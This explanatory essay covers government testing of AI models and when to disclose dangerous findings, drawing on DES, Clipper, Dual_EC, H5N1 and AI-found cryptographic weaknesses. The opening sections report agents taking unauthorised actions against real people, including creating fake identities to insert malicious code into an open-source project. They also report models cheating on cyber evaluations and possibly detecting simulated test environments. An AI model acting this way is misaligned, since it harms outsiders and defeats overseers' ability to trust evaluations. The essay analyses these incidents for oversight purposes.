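Both findings can be right, because Astra may behave better on ordinary work but worse in a rare situation where an attack would help it finish a hard task. A more capable model is also more likely to complete an attack that a weaker one would attempt and fail, although AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised activity more often. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have detected signs that its surroundings were simulated, so 29.2% is not a forecast of how often customers will see this behaviour. The result is still evidence that the average in a developer's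 own tests can miss a serious problem, which is a strong argument for a second tester.

AISI's own testing has also caused trouble. In early August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project.

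AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the actions had failed and that the institute existed to find such behaviour. That is partly fair, but AISI was testing models known for their hacking skills and should have made sure they couldn't reach the internet.

### Who publishes what

AISI behaved very differently afterwards from the Army or the CIA. It published an account of the incident, then described its security changes on 1 October and, on 23 October, its investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted that way. In July it had also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That finding casts some doubt on AISI's scores, but its willingness to publish such evidence makes its alarming reports easier to believe.

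CAISI, the American institute, publishes less, and officials reportedly paused its public reports, but it can still work publicly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the Chinese developer Moonshot launched the model but before the planned release of its weights. The NSA has published no results from its classified tests.

| Mark of a good tester | AISI | CAISI | NSA |
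|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Builds demanding tests, but has made serious setup errors | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Expert hackers and secret threat information, but outsiders cannot judge its tests |
| Independence | Civilian, but relies on developers for early access | Civilian, but relies on developers and can be told to keep quiet | Wants to use the models it tests |
| Duty to those at risk | Warns the public and developers, but cannot stop a release | Advises the government and developers, but cannot stop a release | Protects government networks, but may have reasons to keep software flaws secret |
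| Record others can check | Publishes methods, results and some of its own failures | Publishes some results | Nothing public |

The NSA may well be the most skilled of the three, and it has good reasons to keep some results secret, so the last column doesn't show that it tests badly. But nobody outside the government can tell whether its tests are good, and the Army's experiments also looked respectable from the outside.

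Britain has drawn on a security agency's expertise while leaving a civilian body, AISI, to run the tests and publish the results. AISI designed its harder simulations in consultation with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, then explained the December results to the public. He warned that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and advised companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

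### Where soldiers and software differ

The history of human experiments is only a partial guide to testing AI. AISI could start the same test 122 times with fresh copies of a model, which is impossible with a person. It can also remove a model's safeguards and push it until it fails, whereas doing the equivalent to a soldier would be a crime.

AI tests also put different people at risk. A drug trial mainly endangers the person who takes the drug, so asking for that person's consent is an obvious protection. The open-source programmers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive didn't know there was a test. AI testers can't ask everyone on the internet for consent, so they have to protect outsiders by isolating their experiments, and tell them quickly if the isolation fails.

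Test results for AI also go out of date sooner than results for drugs. PB is the same chemical it was in 1991, so doctors can still learn from what happened to the people who took it. Anthropic had a better version of Mythos within about a month, and a developer can change a model's behaviour between the government's test and the public release. A tester that sees a model only once, during a 30-day preview, may describe a version that customers never use. But a short drug trial can also give false reassurance, because some harms appear only decades later.

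Good records are much easier to keep for software tests than for drugs given to troops. Researchers who study Gulf War veterans still have to ask them how many pills they remember taking. Computers can log every command an AI agent gives, and an agency could let a cleared outsider replay its tests years later without publishing any of them.

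## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

When a tester publishes a dangerous weakness, the information reaches both the people who could repair the weakness and those who could exploit it. How much each group gains varies a great deal between fields, so routine publication can make sense in software but be reckless in virology.

### When disclosure favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that, as with marginal risk, publishing a result does little harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves or got it from each other. It also does little harm if they can't use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Theory mainly helps experts, while working code or a trained model also helps people who couldn't have built it themselves.

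Defenders likewise gain little from a warning about something they already knew. They also need a fix, which means that one has to exist, somebody has to look for it, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful, so attackers may well find the same ones. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the ordinary key to one door, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant physically replacing locks. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build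 a bomb but does not help other countries protect themselves from one.

Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because a rival soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good basis for a journal's rules, since otherwise every researcher can use the others as an excuse to publish. It is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, because waiting would then protect almost nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits unrelated to security, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

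### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. A revised version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

Critics wondered whether the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the lookup tables that DES uses to scramble data. The agency had been involved in their design, and nobody would explain how IBM had chosen the numbers.

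They also thought the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, was too short. DES used a 56-bit key, while one of IBM's earlier ciphers had used 128 bits. According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they compromised. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key within a day by trying every possibility.

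The critics were wrong about the S-boxes in DES, which IBM had secretly strengthened against differential cryptanalysis. When Biham and Shamir rediscovered that attack around 1990, they found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and that small changes to the S-boxes made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

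Because of that secrecy, Japanese engineers didn't know about the attack when they published a cipher called FEAL in 1987. Biham and Shamir later used the attack to break the standard version of FEAL.

The critics were right that the DES key was too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, so it would have needed about nine days to try all 2^56 keys, and half that to find a key on average. It would have taken an average of more than three years to find a 64-bit key, and less than half an hour to find a 48-bit key, the length the NSA wanted.

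The NSA helped strengthen DES against differential cryptanalysis and also helped shorten its key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. In 1978 the Senate intelligence committee cleared the agency of tampering with the design, but outsiders could not check this for themselves until Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders could calculate the danger of the short key from the beginning because they needed only the published cipher.

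### Clipper and Dual_EC

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen in with legal authority. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. During a call, the chip also sent a block of data that let anyone holding both halves recover the key for that conversation.

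The administration let five outside experts examine Skipjack, and they judged it strong. Cryptographers have found no practical attack on the full cipher since the NSA declassified it in 1998. The weakness was in the access system. In 1994 Blaze, who later published the master-key flaw, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data block from forgery. A computer could try all 65,536 possible values in under an hour, and the user could then have a properly encrypted conversation that the police could not unlock. Few people bought the chip in any case, and the government gave up on it.

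The reviewers had examined the cipher well under security rules. But Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with the device, and the public might not have learned of it if only cleared experts could have tested the chip.

Dual_EC, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers from which computers make keys, was a more serious case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the Bureau of Standards, included it in a standard in 2006. The NSA had promoted the method and supplied two of its constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. The generator multiplies Q by a secret number to produce its output, and multiplies P by the same number to produce its next secret state.

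In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q might know a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person could multiply an output by *d* to get the generator's next state, and then predict everything it produced afterwards. The standard leaves out 16 bits of each output, but an attacker who knows *d* can try all the possibilities. Finding *d* from P and Q is impractical for everyone else.

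Shumow and Ferguson showed that a back door was possible, but not that the NSA had one. NIST left the method in the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST then told people to stop using it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published proof that the NSA kept *d*.

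The back door was also useful to others. Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, had used Dual_EC in some of its products with its own value for the constant Q. In 2015 it disclosed that someone had altered its code. Researchers found that in 2012 the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, which would have let whoever chose it read traffic that customers thought was private.

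The NSA's advice was therefore valuable for one part of DES and probably harmful in Dual_EC, and both times the agency told outsiders to trust it. NIST had already found a better way to use secret expertise when it chose DES's replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open competition that began in 1997 and required entrants to explain their designs. The NSA gave its opinion on the candidates, but two Belgians designed the winner.

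### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. The NIH helped fund both projects to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic.

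In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, made a nonbinding recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government hoped to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but found no workable way to do so. US policy had few options between open publication and classification, and export and freedom-of-information laws made it harder to share the papers privately with selected people.

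The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing from the researchers. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had assumed. Most members also decided that the papers would not immediately help someone cause harm and could help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been arranged to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

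Health agencies look for known mutations in H5N1 samples, including those from American dairy cattle since 2024. But known mutations give only partial warning, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers since 2012, which is mildly reassuring, though a single misuse could be catastrophic.

US policy has since focused on whether scientists should do such experiments at all. In 2014 the government paused funding for work that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews, and it later approved new H5N1 projects by both men. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new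 policy within 120 days. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis. The White House missed its September deadline, and at the start of 2026 the pause was still in force with no replacement policy.

Reviewing experiments before they begin has an advantage over reviewing papers, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, the virus exists and several people know how to make it. Early review does not cover privately funded work, for which the order requested a separate plan.

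### Why nobody can patch a virus

Programmers can fix a software flaw by changing the code, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system, so defenders have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Sometimes they fail, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine.

Covid shows how long it takes to protect people from a new virus, even when the work goes well. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. At the end of 2021, about 40% of the world's people still had not had a dose. Software companies expect updates to reach most users much faster.

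Publishing that genome was still clearly right. The virus was already spreading, so an attacker gained very little from the information, while vaccine makers could not start without it. The H5N1 papers described viruses that existed only in two laboratories, so the case for publishing them depended much more on whether the details would help defenders. A vaccine developer can prepare for H5N1 without instructions for making it spread more easily.

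### Flaws found by AI

The usual argument for disclosure still holds when an AI model finds an ordinary software flaw, because the flaw can be fixed and other people's models might find it too. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. The developers confirmed it and released patches before telling the public, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after an agreed delay, often 90 days.

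AI makes that timetable harder to keep. Open-source maintainers already have a long queue of unpatched flaws, and attackers can use a model to turn a published fix into a working attack before users install the fix. AI also enlarges the group that benefits most from publication, because someone who could not have used a technical notice before may now be able to give it to a model and get an attack back. A fixed deadline that favours defenders when a project receives five reports could easily favour attackers when it receives five hundred. People who find flaws should probably report the worst ones first and hold back technical details until most users have updated.

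Releasing a model that finds software flaws is a bigger decision than publishing a single flaw. A patch can fix a published flaw, but the model can find flaws in programs that the model's developer has never looked at. The argument that disclosing flaws helps security therefore doesn't apply to releasing models.

Shevlane and Dafoe gave a similar warning about AI in general, though they mostly had impersonation in mind. Criminals had used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Tools that detect AI output only partly solve the problem. When researchers filtered fake articles through a detector built with a model called Grover, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

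### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

AI companies found three sets of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 and handled each differently.

| Finding | Whom the companies told first | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and a shortened version of AES (July) | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | Full papers, with code for the HAWK attack |
| Mathematics behind two new encryption standards (November) | Several cryptographers and the US government | Four full papers |
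| Some encryption now in use on the internet (December) | The US government | That the weaknesses exist, but no methods |

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to survive attacks by quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds them large enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that expert reviewers had missed for two years. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of finding a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

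Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a different team had used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by another mathematical route. Secrecy would therefore not have protected the scheme for long. Publication was an easy choice in this case because nobody was using HAWK and the fix was simply not to adopt it.

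The AES result was also harmless in practice. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos improved an attack on a seven-round version that researchers use for study. The attack still requires the target to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible. Mythos took about a week to produce the result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Outside experts may struggle to check such results if models produce many more of them.

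The November papers were about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024 to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

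Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic gave several cryptographers the findings on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Rumours spread in the meantime. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* says that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a digital fingerprint of the main paper's title, and that someone had worked out the title from it by the next morning. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, asked why it was left to people like him to reassure the public.

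The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 researchers, published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, considers this independent assessment the important part of the story. A short notice a few days earlier that no deployed system was at risk could have prevented much of the panic without revealing the method.

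### The discoveries that stayed secret

Two days later, on 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued an assessment with the NSA and CISA. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but did not specify which. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies reached their conclusions with the companies involved.

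The assessment found no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true, because an attack could be too slow or expensive for ordinary criminals and still worry an agency that must keep its secrets for decades.

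On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

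Outsiders can guess which systems are affected. The companies recommend replacing them with post-quantum ones, so the weaknesses are probably in older methods for exchanging keys or signing messages. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve system. This is a hint at most, because the threat from quantum computers is also a reason to replace P-256. But it illustrates why such a secret is hard to keep, since advice about which encryption to replace also helps attackers work out where to look.

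Replacement encryption exists, but adoption will be slow. American and British authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that a June executive order gives US agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, so its owners would have to replace it.

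Intelligence agencies store encrypted data that they hope to read later, and even a complete encryption upgrade would not protect the messages they have already copied. In this respect, those messages are more like people already infected with a virus than like vulnerable computers, which can still be patched.

All this makes a good case for withholding the methods for now. A bank can install new encryption without knowing how an attack works, but an attacker could use the details against everyone who hasn't installed it yet. However, two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, so others will probably do the same. GCHQ's early lead in public-key cryptography lasted only a few years, and its rivals had no AI models to help them. The companies also have to protect their findings from theft, which may be harder than not publishing them.

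Because of the secrecy, outsiders, much like the critics of DES, cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or test the companies' claim that the new standards do not share them. The NSA spies on foreign communications, so it could benefit from learning of the weaknesses early. Its public call to replace vulnerable encryption counts in its favour, because an agency that only wanted to exploit the flaws would have said nothing. It is not publicly known whether the companies told any other government before December.

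Limited outside review would help. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had already asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Reports of failed attacks are especially useful because they are evidence that a scheme is strong and give attackers little help. The companies could also show the secret findings to a few independent cryptographers in several countries, let them publish a verdict without the method, and set a date for releasing the rest.
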